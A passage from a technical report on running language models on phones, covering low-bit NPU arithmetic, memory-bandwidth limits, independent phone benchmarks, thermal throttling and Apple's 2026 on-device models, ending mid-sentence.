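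Qualcomm claims its new chip has up to 50% faster prefill than the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, but only for INT4 models. Android Authority warns against reading this as a 50% gain in overall AI performance. The new NPU still supports INT2, but Qualcomm gives no speed or energy figure for it. This omission is weak evidence that 2-bit arithmetic doesn't yet offer a large advantage.

Qualcomm also says the NPU can run mixture-of-experts models with up to 30 billion parameters, which would take up to 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter. The company plans to keep the experts in the phone's flash storage, load them into memory as needed, and cache some of them.

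How well this works depends on how often the phone has to read weights from storage. The active weights take about 1.5 GB per token at 4 bits. If storage can deliver 4 GB per second and a tenth of those weights are missing from memory, loading them takes 38 milliseconds and limits decoding to about 27 tokens per second. If half are missing, the limit falls to about 5 tokens per second. At 2 bits per weight, the whole model would take 7.5 GB, which would fit in memory on some phones with more than 12 GB. For this kind of model, INT2 could be more useful for saving memory than for its arithmetic.

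### Peak operations and decoding speed

Chip makers often advertise AI performance in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, but this figure is a poor guide to how fast a chip can generate text. Wei and colleagues ran BitNet's 2-billion-parameter model at 49 tokens per second on a Snapdragon phone. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes about 0.2 trillion operations per second, less than 0.5% of the 45 TOPS that Qualcomm claims for the NPU in its X Elite laptop chip.

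A processor with a much higher peak speed can even be slower. When Wei and colleagues timed a typical decoding step with 4-bit weights, a Qualcomm NPU took 3.8 times as long as the X Elite's CPU, which reaches less than 1 TOPS. The NPU's matrix unit, which provides nearly all its peak speed, went unused while slower parts of the chip expanded the weights.

Marketing also affects which figures are available. mashdigi's *Qualcomm using a memory module package in the Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme* reports that Qualcomm advertises 80 TOPS for its newer laptop chips but did not give a figure for the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, which has an NPU of the same generation. A Qualcomm representative said the company gave a figure for laptops mainly because Microsoft had required 40 TOPS for its Copilot+ PCs.

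### Would native one-bit hardware help?

If memory speed limits decoding, faster arithmetic won't make a model generate text faster. *PD-Swap* (2025) reviews accelerators that run ternary models through lookup tables on FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits. Even on this purpose-built hardware, reading weights and the KV cache from main memory takes up most of the decoding time.

Memory speed matters less as compression improves, because the processor has to unpack more weights for each byte it reads. A byte holds about 1.5 weights at 5.2 bits each and about 7 at 1.125 bits, almost five times as many. At some point, unpacking the weights takes longer than fetching them from memory.

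Georganas and colleagues measured where this happens on Intel CPUs. In their compact ternary format, a block of 32 weights takes 6.9 bytes when 40% of the weights are zero. The table compares the time each core needs to fetch a block with the time it needs to unpack and use one. The fetch time is calculated from the core's share of the measured memory bandwidth.

| Core | Fetching | Unpacking and arithmetic | Limit |
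| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrow Lake, performance | 9.1 cycles | 5.0 cycles | Memory |
| Arrow Lake, efficiency | 7.6 cycles | 8.0 cycles | About equal |
| Lunar Lake, performance | 2.1 cycles | 5.0 cycles | Processor |
| Lunar Lake, efficiency | 1.9 cycles | 8.0 cycles | Processor |

The two chips have the same types of core, but Lunar Lake has eight cores sharing about 108 GB per second of memory bandwidth, while Arrow Lake has 24 sharing 98. On Arrow Lake, the compact format made decoding up to 15% faster than a simpler 2-bit format. On Lunar Lake's CPU, it was slower for every model and took about twice as long in a test of a single large matrix. On Lunar Lake's graphics processor, which uses the same memory, the compact format was up to 22% faster. So the limit on speed depends on which part of the chip runs the model as well as on the chip's memory.

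The iPhone 18 Pro's reported bandwidth of 115 GB per second is close to Lunar Lake's, so very compact formats could run into the same problem on a phone's CPU. Unpacking may also be one reason Bonsai reached only a little over half its theoretical speed on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, though PrismML's figures don't isolate its effect. Better software could recover some of the lost speed. In PrismML's modified copy of llama.cpp, llama.cpp's original ternary format ran about twice as fast on Lunar Lake's CPU as the 2-bit format PrismML had added.

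Native arithmetic has a clearer advantage in prefill. Geens and colleagues' best ternary designs used 2.2 times less chip area than designs with multipliers, so a chip maker could fit about twice as much arithmetic into the same space. The advantage was largest with 16-bit floating-point activations and smaller with small-integer activations.

For a 27-billion-parameter model on an NPU that sustains 35 TOPS, the arithmetic for processing a 2,000-token prompt (prefill) takes 3 seconds. Generating a 300-token answer at Bonsai's measured 11 tokens per second takes another 27 seconds. Doubling the arithmetic speed would cut the total only from 30 seconds to 29. With a 10,000-token prompt, the total would fall from 43 seconds to 35. Real NPUs run below their peak, so prefill would take a larger share of the time and native support would save more. Native support would help most with agents that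 read long documents or tool results.

Energy measurements suggest that it matters more for a model to run on the NPU at all than for the NPU to support its exact format. Wei and colleagues compared several ways of running BitNet's 2-billion-parameter model on a Snapdragon 8 Gen 3:

| Method | Reading, joules per token | Writing, joules per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NPU, native 4-bit | 0.0073 | 0.134 |
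| NPU, emulated 2-bit | 0.0080 | 0.101 |
| CPU, emulated 2-bit | 0.196 | 0.490 |

Moving the 2-bit model from the CPU to the NPU cut the energy used for writing almost fivefold and for reading about 25-fold. On the NPU, the emulated 2-bit version used 25% less energy than the native 4-bit version for writing but 10% more for reading. Native 2-bit arithmetic might remove that 10% penalty and save some more energy, but these measurements give no reason to expect another fivefold gain.

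The sceptical view is therefore mostly right about short chats, where writing the reply takes most of the time. It is weaker for long prompts and for processors that read compact weights faster than they can unpack them.

### From a research kernel to a useful feature

A new number format becomes useful in stages, starting with a research kernel (a small, specialised program for one operation). A format may appear on a specification sheet years before it reduces battery use. The table shows which stage weights of about two bits had reached by December 2026.

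| Stage | What it adds | Progress with 2-bit weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research kernel | Proof that the method works on real chips | *T-MAC*, July 2024 |
| Mainstream runtime | Ordinary users can run such models | llama.cpp has a ternary format, but PrismML's 2-bit format is in a modified copy |
| Documented instruction | Programmers can use the hardware directly | Product briefs list INT2 |
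| Developer tools | App makers can use it without writing kernels | Google's tools support the chip, which doesn't establish support for INT2 |
| Shipped system feature | Many people use it | Apple's on-device model has roughly 2-bit weights |
| Outside energy measurement | Evidence of the actual saving | Emulated 2-bit only |

The stages don't have to happen in order. Apple shipped its 2-bit model without waiting for native 2-bit arithmetic, because the saving in memory was useful by itself. The biggest obstacle for outside developers is access to the hardware. In 2025, Wei and colleagues wanted to speed up prefill by expanding 2-bit weights only to 4 bits and using the Qualcomm NPU's native 4-bit arithmetic, but Qualcomm had not opened those instructions to developers. They describe Apple's NPUs as even more closed, since developers can reach them only through high-level tools. Google's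 *Qualcomm NPU (AI Engine Direct) with LiteRT* lists the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 as supported, which helps app makers but doesn't give them low-level control of the NPU.

The history of 4-bit support gives a rough idea of the delays. Qualcomm announced its first phone chip with INT4, the Snapdragon 8 Gen 2, in November 2022. Qualcomm's developer guide listed the format by May 2024, at most 18 months later. Wei and colleagues, working outside Qualcomm, published their energy measurements in November 2025, about three years after the announcement. By then, Microsoft and Google were already using 4-bit models on consumer devices.

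INT2 appeared in September 2025. If it follows INT4's schedule, developers would have documentation by spring 2027 and outside energy measurements around autumn 2028. One case is weak evidence, however, and INT4's delays may have been shorter than they appear, since the guide may have listed it before May 2024 and somebody else may have measured its energy use earlier. INT2 could also move faster because developers already have lookup kernels and 2-bit models to test. Still, a forecast for 2027 should assume that most phones will expand one- and two-bit weights before multiplying them.

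## Independent tests of models on phones

Since August 2026, a public benchmark has measured both how well small models answer questions and how fast they run on real phones. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores the answers, and Liquid AI, a start-up that makes small models, measures the speed. The best phone models now do well on graduate-level science questions, but some of the highest-scoring models generate so much reasoning that a phone could take 15 minutes to produce a single answer.

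### How the phone benchmark works

Most small models score near zero on tests designed for frontier models, so those tests are of little use for comparing them. Published scores also tend to be for a model at its original precision, while a phone runs a compressed copy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) gives both problems as reasons for a separate benchmark.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology*, a model qualifies if it fits in 8 GB, including the KV cache for 8,000 tokens, at a nominal 4 bits per weight or fewer. Its overall score is the simple average of its scores on five tests.

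| Test | Task | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BFCL (subset) | Call the right software tool, or decline if none fits | 640 tasks |
| IFBench | Follow exact instructions, such as word counts | 294 prompts |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts, or admit to not knowing them | 6,000 questions |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 198 questions |
| MATH-500 | Solve school competition problems | 500 problems |

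Half of the AA-Omniscience score is accuracy. The other half rewards a model for not guessing:

**non-hallucination = 1 − (wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly)**

The prompt and answer together can take up to 16,000 tokens, and an attempt counts as wrong if the model runs out before giving its final answer. Artificial Analysis calls this limit lenient because phones often allow fewer than 4,000.

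Liquid AI measures speed with its own software, Pipette. The phone processes a 1,024-token prompt and generates a 256-token response. According to Liquid AI's *Introducing Pipette*, the software discards a warm-up run, then takes five measurements, checking before each that the phone is cool and idle. The phones sit in a climate-controlled lab.

The quality scores don't come from phones. Artificial Analysis treats them as independent of the device, and Liquid AI's *Pipette at a Glance* says Pipette's own quality tests run on a server graphics processor. Testing off the phone is a reasonable way to judge the answers, since the compressed model is the same everywhere, but the scores don't reflect how long a phone would take to produce those answers.

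### From first place to 18 points

Artificial Analysis scored 41 compressed models at launch, and 33 of them ran successfully on an iPhone 17 Pro. Nanbeige4.2-3B and Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B tied for first place with 63 points.

Artificial Analysis also calculated what each model would score if it had to stop after 60 seconds of writing on that phone, and the ranking changed completely.

| Model | Score, 16,000-token limit | Score, one-minute limit | Time for the standard request |
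| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 18 | 21.4 s |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 38 | 8.0 s |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning | 61 | 14 | over 25 s |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 58 | 47 | 5.7 s |

Nanbeige generates about 14 tokens per second on the iPhone 17 Pro, or about 850 a minute. It usually needs more than that to finish reasoning, and an unfinished answer gets no credit. An answer that uses the full 16,000 tokens could take 19 minutes. LFM2.5-8B-A1B completes the standard request in 5.7 seconds, so it must generate at least 45 tokens per second, or 2,700 a minute.

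LFM2.5-8B-A1B is fast because it is a mixture-of-experts model with only 1.5 billion of its 8.5 billion parameters active. But it uses a lot of memory. Liquid AI measured a peak of 5.29 GiB on a Galaxy S26 Ultra. LFM2.5-2.6B needs less than half as much, 2.3 GB on the iPhone, so the faster model suits phones with memory to spare.

Token use varies even more than speed. Qwen3.5 9B wrote 74.5 million tokens in one pass through the tests, while Google's Gemma 4 E4B wrote 5.2 million in reasoning mode. Their scores were within two points of each other. If a pass means asking each of the 7,632 questions once, Qwen used about 9,800 tokens per question and Gemma about 680. In reasoning mode, 29% of Qwen's answers reached the 16,000-token limit before they were finished.

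When the limit is raised to 64,000 tokens, Ling 3.0 Tiny becomes a third leader, with 66 points. But that much context doesn't fit in a phone's memory, and writing 64,000 tokens would take about 20 minutes even at 55 tokens per second.

Artificial Analysis's first chart can therefore mislead. It plots the 16,000-token score against the time for a 256-token response, so Nanbeige appears to score 63 points in 21 seconds. That time shows how fast the phone runs the model but, as Artificial Analysis notes, doesn't reflect how much the model writes. The one-minute score better indicates what someone waiting for an answer would get, though it is slightly too high because it excludes the time spent reading the prompt.

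Two 9-billion-parameter models peaked at 6.9 GB of memory on the iPhone 17 Pro, more than the 6 GB that PrismML considers available to an app. Artificial Analysis warns that this leaves little room for the operating system and other apps, so 6 GB is still a sensible planning figure.

### A smaller model takes the lead

By November 30, 2026, Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, had taken first place. *L'IA sur smartphone*, Rozier's French guide to the benchmark, lists it at 69 points. With a one-minute limit, LFM2.5-8B-A1B still led, scoring 52 on an iPhone 18 Pro, and LFM3-1.7B came second.

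LFM3-1.7B generates 53 tokens per second on the iPhone 17 Pro and 80 on the iPhone 18 Pro. This 51% increase almost exactly matches the 50% increase in memory bandwidth that Apple announced. The model takes up about 1 GB, so both phones reach about 70% of the speed their bandwidth allows. This is good evidence that bandwidth still limits how fast small models run.

Faster phones alone won't make up for a model's very long reasoning. At a 50% higher speed, Nanbeige would generate about 1,300 tokens in a minute instead of 850. Developers can do more by training models to reason briefly. Liquid AI, for example, penalized length when it trained LFM3.

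Much of LFM3's lead comes from declining to answer questions instead of answering them incorrectly. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) reports an accuracy of 7% and a non-hallucination rate of 93% on the public part of AA-Omniscience. These average to 50, which is also what a model would score if it declined every question. Nanbeige's non-hallucination rate was 33% at launch, and no model's accuracy exceeded 15%, so its average was at most 24. That difference of at least 26 points on one of five tests accounts for at least 5 points of LFM3's 6-point overall lead.

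Knowing when to decline is valuable, especially for a small model. But the overall score is a poor basis for estimating a lag, because a phone model can rise in the ranking by declining at the right times, without knowing more or solving any new problems. It is more impressive that LFM3 roughly matches Nanbeige on the rest of the benchmark while running almost four times as fast.

### How far phones trail on science questions

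GPQA Diamond is the best test here for estimating how far phone models lag behind the frontier, because Epoch AI lists dated scores on it for past frontier models. The table shows the estimated lag for four models small enough for a phone, calculated by subtracting dates as before.

| Phone-size model | Released | Score | First frontier model to match it | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EXAONE Deep 7.8B | March 2025 | 62.6 | o1 (75), December 2024 | 3.4 months |
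| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 61.1 | o1-mini, high setting (62), September 2024 | 10.7 months |
| Qwen3.5 9B | By August 2026 | 79 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (79), February 2025 | At most 18 months |
| LFM3-1.7B | October 2026 | 63.4 | o1 (75), December 2024 | 22.7 months |

The lag for Qwen3.5 9B is the most useful because its score comes from a compressed copy that runs on a phone. The 18-month lag is measured to August 24, 2026, when Artificial Analysis published the score, which was after the model's release. A model from the next generation, Qwen 3.6, appeared in April 2026. If Qwen3.5 9B came out before that, its lag is no more than about 14 months.

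The set-ups differ, so these are rough estimates. Artificial Analysis tested Qwen3.5 9B at about 4 bits per weight and with the 16,000-token limit, while the frontier models ran in data centres without a phone's constraints. The other three scores in the table are not from the phone benchmark. Compression seems to have lowered Qwen's score only slightly on this test, since Liquid AI reports 80.4 for the model in its own comparison. A small error in the score wouldn't change the estimated lag much. A score of 77 would match o3-mini from January 2025 and lengthen the lag by less than a month, while a score of 80 would match Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 and shorten it by a month.

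Phones therefore probably lag the frontier by one to two years on graduate-level science. The lag is about one year for a 9-billion-parameter model that nearly fills the available memory, and about two years for one that takes up 1 GB and answers quickly. EXAONE's 3.4-month lag is misleadingly short because frontier scores jumped with o1.

For comparison, the best model for an RTX 5090 trailed the frontier by about 12 months on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2026. GPQA Diamond favors small models, which makes the phone's extra delay look small. Li found that models of a fixed size improved fastest on that test. Frontier developers have also moved on to harder tests, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a current index of nine tests that doesn't include GPQA Diamond. Only AA-Omniscience appears in both that index and the phone benchmark.

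A one-minute limit would presumably lengthen the lag, but Artificial Analysis gives results under that limit only as an overall average, so the calculation can't be repeated for GPQA Diamond.

### Facts and long tasks

Phone models answer factual questions far less accurately than their science scores might suggest. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience at launch was 15%, by Ornith-1.0-9B. The same class of model scored 79% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning can make up for missing knowledge and random guessing gets 25%. Many AA-Omniscience questions are difficult, so the 15% score doesn't mean that a phone gets 85% of everyday questions wrong.

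Liquid AI's two generations of models follow the same pattern. LFM3-1.7B has 35% fewer parameters than LFM2.5-2.6B. It scored higher on GPQA Diamond, 63.4 against 57.8, but its accuracy on the public AA-Omniscience questions was lower, 7.1% against 8.8%. This fits Li's finding that knowledge depends much more on a model's size than on its release date. Liquid AI also acknowledges that larger models still do better on knowledge. Search raised LFM3's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, from 7.2 to 13.9.

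Artificial Analysis left long agentic tasks out of the phone benchmark. Small models rarely finish tests such as Terminal-Bench 2.1, and scores near zero would do little to show which model is better. LFM3-1.7B's score of 69 therefore doesn't measure its performance on long tasks, where compression hurt the Bonsai models most.

That reason for leaving them out is already weakening. Liquid AI published these scores in October:

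| Test | LFM2.5-2.6B | LFM3-1.7B | Qwen3.5 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutomationBench (tasks in business apps) | 0.9 | 41.3 | 15.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 18.0 | 43.4 | 51.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 0 | 12.9 | 18.0 |

These scores are high enough to distinguish between small models, so an independent test of this kind would now be informative. However, the scores come from Liquid AI itself, which gave LFM3 extra training on agentic work. They are also weak evidence of performance on phones, because agents often need much more context than the 4,000 tokens typical of phone apps. For comparison, PrismML reports 70.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for Qwen3.8-27B at full precision, though it may have used different agent software.

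### Liquid AI as both tester and competitor

Liquid AI has a conflict of interest. At launch, it made three of the six models with the best trade-offs between score and speed on the iPhone 17 Pro. It also made the top two models in the one-minute ranking and now makes the overall leader.

The quality scores are fairly trustworthy because Artificial Analysis runs those tests itself. The speed measurements require more trust in Liquid AI, because all the public results come from its own devices, though Artificial Analysis says it validated the method and Liquid AI has published the code. Reproducing the iPhone results exactly also requires building the app from source, because the app reads the chip's temperature through a private interface that Apple doesn't allow in App Store apps. The one-minute ranking depends directly on these speeds, since each model's token allowance is its speed in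 tokens per second multiplied by 60.

Choices about what to measure could matter more than false measurements, which outsiders could expose by running the code. The standard request has a fairly short prompt, and models differ greatly in how much they slow down as the text grows. On a Galaxy S26 Ultra, Granite 4.0 H 350M kept 78% of its writing speed when the input grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens, while the similarly sized Granite 4.0 350M kept 34%. Liquid AI also used a Galaxy S26 Ultra, one of the phones in the benchmark, to search for LFM3's design. That should make the model faster on that phone, but the advantage may be smaller on others.

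The benchmark is also unsuitable for comparing phones. Liquid AI's *Limitations and Future Directions* explains that Android phones run the models on the CPU, because no GPU software was consistently faster, while iPhones use the GPU. LFM3-1.7B generates 47 tokens per second on the Galaxy S26 Ultra and 53 on the iPhone 17 Pro, but the difference reflects software as well as chips. Liquid AI excluded NPUs because none could run enough of the models, and it has not yet published results for Apple's built-in model.

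### MLPerf keeps the models fixed

MLPerf, a family of industry benchmarks, is better suited to comparing hardware. In June 2026, MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind it, added language models to MLPerf Mobile for the first time. The Android app runs three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and measures their speed and accuracy on short sets of exam questions and instructions. On the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, the app can run the largest model on the NPU, which Pipette can't yet do.

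MLPerf Client is a similar test for laptops and desktops. Version 1.0 included Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and a small Phi model (MLCommons, 2025). The current version, 1.6, measures how soon a PC starts to respond and how quickly it then generates text. MLCommons developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, Qualcomm and PC makers (MLCommons, 2026). These companies also have an interest in the results, but they compete with one another, so the others would probably object to a test that favoured one of them.

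MLPerf keeps its models fixed, which makes it easier to see whether devices are getting faster but makes the benchmark nearly useless for tracking capability. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, dates from July 2024 and scored 26 on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's table, about the score expected from random guessing. A forecast needs benchmarks of both speed and capability, since a phone can improve by running the same model faster or by running a better one.

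### Heat and battery over longer use

Pipette lets a phone cool before every measurement, so it shows how fast the phone answers the first question. Several academic studies have examined how phones perform on later questions.

In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) had phones write the same essay 20 times with a one-second pause between runs. The model was Qwen 2.5 1.5B at 4 bits, which takes up less than 1 GB. An iPhone 16 Pro began at 40 tokens per second and slowed sharply from the third run, after about 45 seconds of writing. It ended at 24 tokens per second, a loss of 41.5%. A laptop with an RTX 4050 graphics chip held about 132 tokens per second, even on battery power.

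Such a slowdown would affect even the one-minute scores. If an iPhone 17 Pro slowed as much as the iPhone 16 Pro did, Nanbeige's speed would fall from 14 to about 8 tokens per second, and a 16,000-token answer would take 33 minutes instead of 19. These figures only illustrate the risk, because newer phones may cool themselves better and Tummalapalli and colleagues tested only one phone of each kind.

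The Galaxy S24 Ultra in the same study slowed less, from 12 to just under 10 tokens per second, but under easier conditions. The researchers kept the screen off and split the prompt into small pieces to limit heat. In earlier runs without these precautions, Android cut the graphics processor to its lowest speed.

A phone can do more work before it overheats if it runs more slowly. *EnerInfer* (2026) describes a test of the same Qwen model on a phone whose case was already at 37 °C. At the default settings, the phone reached its temperature limit after 40 seconds and 690 tokens. At a more energy-saving setting, it lasted 165 seconds and generated 1,784 tokens, about 2.6 times as many, but its speed fell from 17 tokens per second to 11.

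Short breaks may not help much. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), an iPhone lost about half its speed within minutes and did not recover during the run. Adding pauses reduced the work completed per hour by 8% to 22%. The experiment trained a model, which is a heavier load than answering questions with one, but an agent that works in the background for an hour could face a similar limit.

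The battery results are easier to compare with PrismML's. The iPhone 16 Pro used 5% of its charge to write 16,380 tokens, or about 3,300 tokens for each 1%. PrismML got 672 tokens for each 1% from the binary Bonsai 27B on a different iPhone. Bonsai's weights take up at least four times as much memory, and the model used about five times as much charge per token, so energy use seems to grow roughly in proportion to the data a phone has to read. At the iPhone 16 Pro's rate, an hour of continuous writing would use a little over a quarter of the battery, even with a model this small.

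More precise energy figures are hard to get. iOS doesn't give apps power readings for each component, so Tummalapalli and colleagues had to rely on the battery percentage. On the Galaxy they estimated 0.146 joules per token, but this counts only the time spent writing. With their settings, reading the prompt took 91 seconds and writing took 60, so the whole run used about 0.37 joules per token written. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) adds that software estimates of power can become inaccurate when a phone overheats and changes speed. Slowing down can also raise the total energy a long session uses, because the work takes longer. The paper suggests that assistants switch to a smaller model when the phone gets hot.

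### Gaps in the current tests

None of these tests measures a current model from question to finished answer on a warm phone. Artificial Analysis tests up-to-date models and scores them carefully, but it combines those scores with speeds from a cool phone. The heat studies use a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2024 and don't check whether its answers are right. None of the tests reports the time and battery charge needed for each correct answer, which would show whether long reasoning is worthwhile on a phone.

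The tests in this section also leave out long tasks. None has a phone search its own files, call several apps and recover from a failed step, although chip makers now advertise this. Such a test would strain memory, cooling and accuracy at the same time, and a model that does well on each separately could still fail.

Outsiders can't yet tell how much NPUs help with the best current models, because MLPerf Mobile runs one older model on one NPU and Pipette doesn't use NPUs at all.

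The comparison with the frontier is also indirect. Artificial Analysis has run some of these small models, including Qwen3.5 9B, on its full frontier index, but the phone benchmark runs compressed copies of them on different tests. Running old and new frontier models on the phone benchmark's five tests would give a direct measure of the lag on each test.

The tests do not yet show whether large models or heavily compressed ones of the same size in memory are better. Artificial Analysis plans to compare models by the memory they use, and Pipette's launch list includes both July versions of Bonsai 27B. That would supply the equal-size comparison missing from PrismML's own results. Artificial Analysis also lists a matching laptop benchmark for late 2026.

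## What announcements by platform and model makers show

Apple, Google and Microsoft decide which AI features on their platforms run locally and which run on servers. Unlike test scores alone, those decisions show what each company trusts a local model to do for millions of people. In September 2026 Apple shipped a 20-billion-parameter model for phones, tablets and Macs, several times larger than its earlier one. But Apple uses it mainly for voices, dictation and short text tasks, and still sends complex reasoning and long chains of actions to servers.

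### A model kept in flash storage

Apple calls its 2026 models the third generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM) and says it built them "in collaboration with Google". Two of the five run on devices. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The larger model is available on the iPhone Air and iPhone 17 Pro, and on recent iPads and Macs with at least 12 GB of memory (Apple, 2026). Less powerful devices run only AFM 3 Core, as an Apple employee confirmed in *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, a thread on the company's developer forum.

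Core Advanced works much like a mixture of experts, but it chooses its experts once per prompt. A standard mixture of experts chooses new ones for every token, so all of them have to be in working memory. Apple keeps the whole model in flash storage, the larger and slower memory that also holds a phone's photos and apps, and says flash is too slow to swap experts for every token. A small separate network therefore chooses a set of experts based on the prompt. The device copies these into working memory and combines them with shared experts that are always in use. The combination then runs like an ordinary small model. Apple calls the technique Instruction-Following Pruning.

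The Next Web's *Apple's real AI story isn't Siri* describes the model as choosing its experts once per prompt, but Apple says the model also reselects them periodically while generating text. Julien Simon, of the newsletter The AI Realist, put the interval at about 32 tokens after watching the model run on a Mac (Simon, 2026, *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*).

Loading experts from storage less often greatly reduces the delay per token. Suppose a model has 4 billion active parameters at 2 bits each, which take 1 GB, and half of that has to be loaded from storage at 4 GB per second. Each load takes 125 milliseconds. Loading experts for every token would limit the model to at most 8 tokens per second. Loading them once every 32 tokens would add only about 4 milliseconds per token, and less if some of the new experts are already in memory.

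Choosing experts for the whole prompt should also speed up prefill, because the chip reads one set of experts instead of nearly all of them. But this is less flexible, since every token in a stretch of text has to use the same experts.

The most important consequence for forecasting is that working memory no longer limits a model's total size. At 2 bits each, 100 billion parameters would take 25 GB of flash storage, which many phones could spare. Qualcomm, too, plans to keep experts in flash.

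The extra parameters would probably help most with knowledge, which depends more on total size than on active size. On Li's fitted line for factual accuracy, going from 3 to 20 billion parameters corresponds to a gain of about 13 percentage points. Core Advanced might gain less, because it can use a fact only if the selected experts contain it, and heavy compression may have removed some facts. Reasoning may improve even less, because the model uses no more computation per token than one with 4 billion parameters.

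### Simon's measurements

Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, so Simon measured the model from outside. He used tools that come with macOS to record which parts of which files the model read, how much memory it used and how much power it drew. For comparison, he ran open models on the same computer, a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip and 48 GB of memory.

The experts are stored in a 4.95 GB file. If that file holds all 20 billion parameters, as Simon's diagram indicates, each takes 4.95 × 8 ÷ 20 = 1.98 bits. Another 636 MiB of model data always stays loaded. If those weights are not also in the file, the average is about 2.2 bits per parameter. Either figure fits Apple's earlier practice, as *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes 2-bit quantisation-aware training for the previous 3-billion-parameter model. Apple says it used quantisation-aware training again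 in 2026 but does not give the number of bits.

Apple therefore already uses a model of this size commercially at about two bits per weight. This is better evidence than a compression company's own benchmarks that such compression is practical, but only for the tasks Apple uses the model for.

Two seconds after a long request, Apple's model held 2.0 GiB of memory, while an open model of the same class held about 15 GiB. Apple's figure includes 0.7 GiB for separate safety models, so the main model held 1.3 GiB. Apple's 4.95 GB model file would take 4.6 GiB if it were held entirely in memory, so flash storage explains only part of the difference. If the open model has a similar number of parameters, most of the saving comes from low-bit weights and the rest from keeping experts in flash.

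A 5 GB model would just fit in the 6 GB that a 12 GB iPhone leaves for an app. Because Apple's model serves the whole system, it can't take up most of the free memory whenever someone dictates a message. Moving the model's experts to flash storage leaves that memory for other apps.

On 20 maths problems, Apple's model used about a third of the energy of the best open build Simon ran, but it finished last of the four models he compared. Its energy saving per correct answer may therefore be smaller. If it solved half as many problems as the open build, for example, it would have used about two-thirds as much energy per correct answer. Some of the saving could come from generating less text, because Apple's on-device model has no reasoning mode.

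The test used only twenty problems, too few for a reliable ranking, and Apple tells developers not to use this model for maths. The results are better evidence about efficiency than about general ability. The test also ran on a powerful laptop, and an iPhone has slower memory and poorer cooling, so its speed and power use could be quite different.

### Apple's own results and the missing report

Apple has published almost nothing about how well Core Advanced handles text, and gives results for the model only on speech. Listeners rated its voices 4.15 out of 5, against 3.87 for the existing system, and graders preferred its dictation to the old system's by 44.7% to 17.6%. In both tests, the model ran with 1 billion active parameters, its smallest setting.

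For text, Apple's side-by-side comparisons cover two other models, each against its own 2025 predecessor.

| Model | New version preferred | Old version preferred | New version's share of decided cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AFM 3 Core (device) | 45.6% | 23.3% | 66% |
| AFM 3 Cloud (server) | 64.7% | 8.7% | 88% |

Apple also compared AFM 3 Cloud Pro, its most capable server model, with AFM 3 Cloud. Overall satisfaction with the Pro model's text answers was roughly 10% higher, and it did 14% better on maths. The Next Web points out that Apple's figures come from its own human evaluations, not independent benchmarks. The figures don't show how far Apple's models lag behind the frontier, because Apple included no frontier model in the comparisons. They suggest that Apple's main server model improved more in a year than its small device model, so the gap between the two may have grown.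 Core Advanced could narrow that gap for people with newer devices, but Apple has not published the comparison.

Apple promised a technical report with benchmarks "later this summer". The previous year's report came out on 17 July (Apple, 2025), but the 2026 report does not appear to have come out by early December. In late October, Simon noted that Apple had not published a model card for Core Advanced either. The missing documents are only weak evidence that the scores are poor, since Apple might have other reasons to wait, such as its agreement with Google.

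The missing scores matter because Apple is well placed to achieve a shorter lag than the one measured for downloadable models. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple distilled its models from Google's Gemini models, which gives it frontier-level teacher models that most small developers lack. Apple also controls the chip and the operating system. Nothing published so far shows that these advantages have put its device model ahead of the best open ones, and Simon's maths test provides slight evidence against this.

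### The work that stays on the device

Apple's instructions to developers are more revealing than its quality scores. *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute* compares the on-device model with the one on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of privacy-protecting servers.

| | Device model | Server model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works offline | Yes | No |
| Amount of use | Unlimited | Daily limit |
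| Reasoning | Not supported | Light, moderate or deep |
| Context | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |

The 4,000-token context alone rules out many agent tasks. The instructions, the user's request, any tool results and the answer all have to fit in about 3,000 English words. A model that reads a few long emails before acting could easily run out of room. The limit also leaves little space for long reasoning.

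Apple's *Foundation Models*, a guide for developers, recommends on-device models for tasks such as summarising text, extracting names and other details, and writing dialogue for games. It recommends a server for tasks that need more reasoning or longer context. Simon found that another Apple guide lists basic maths, code and logical reasoning as "capabilities to avoid" with the on-device model.

Apple divides its own features in a similar way. Core Advanced produces Siri's new voices and turns speech into punctuated text. Agentic tool use and complex reasoning go to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Apple also lists Siri AI, the new version of its assistant, among the features that rely on server models. Parts of Siri AI still run locally, including the index it uses to search a person's messages and photos. The phone can therefore transcribe a request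 and speak the answer while a server does the harder reasoning.

This division is good evidence of what a device can already do. Apple would be unlikely to switch its customers to a new dictation system that drained the battery or made more mistakes than the old one. It is weaker evidence of what a device can't do, because Apple could have several reasons for using a server:

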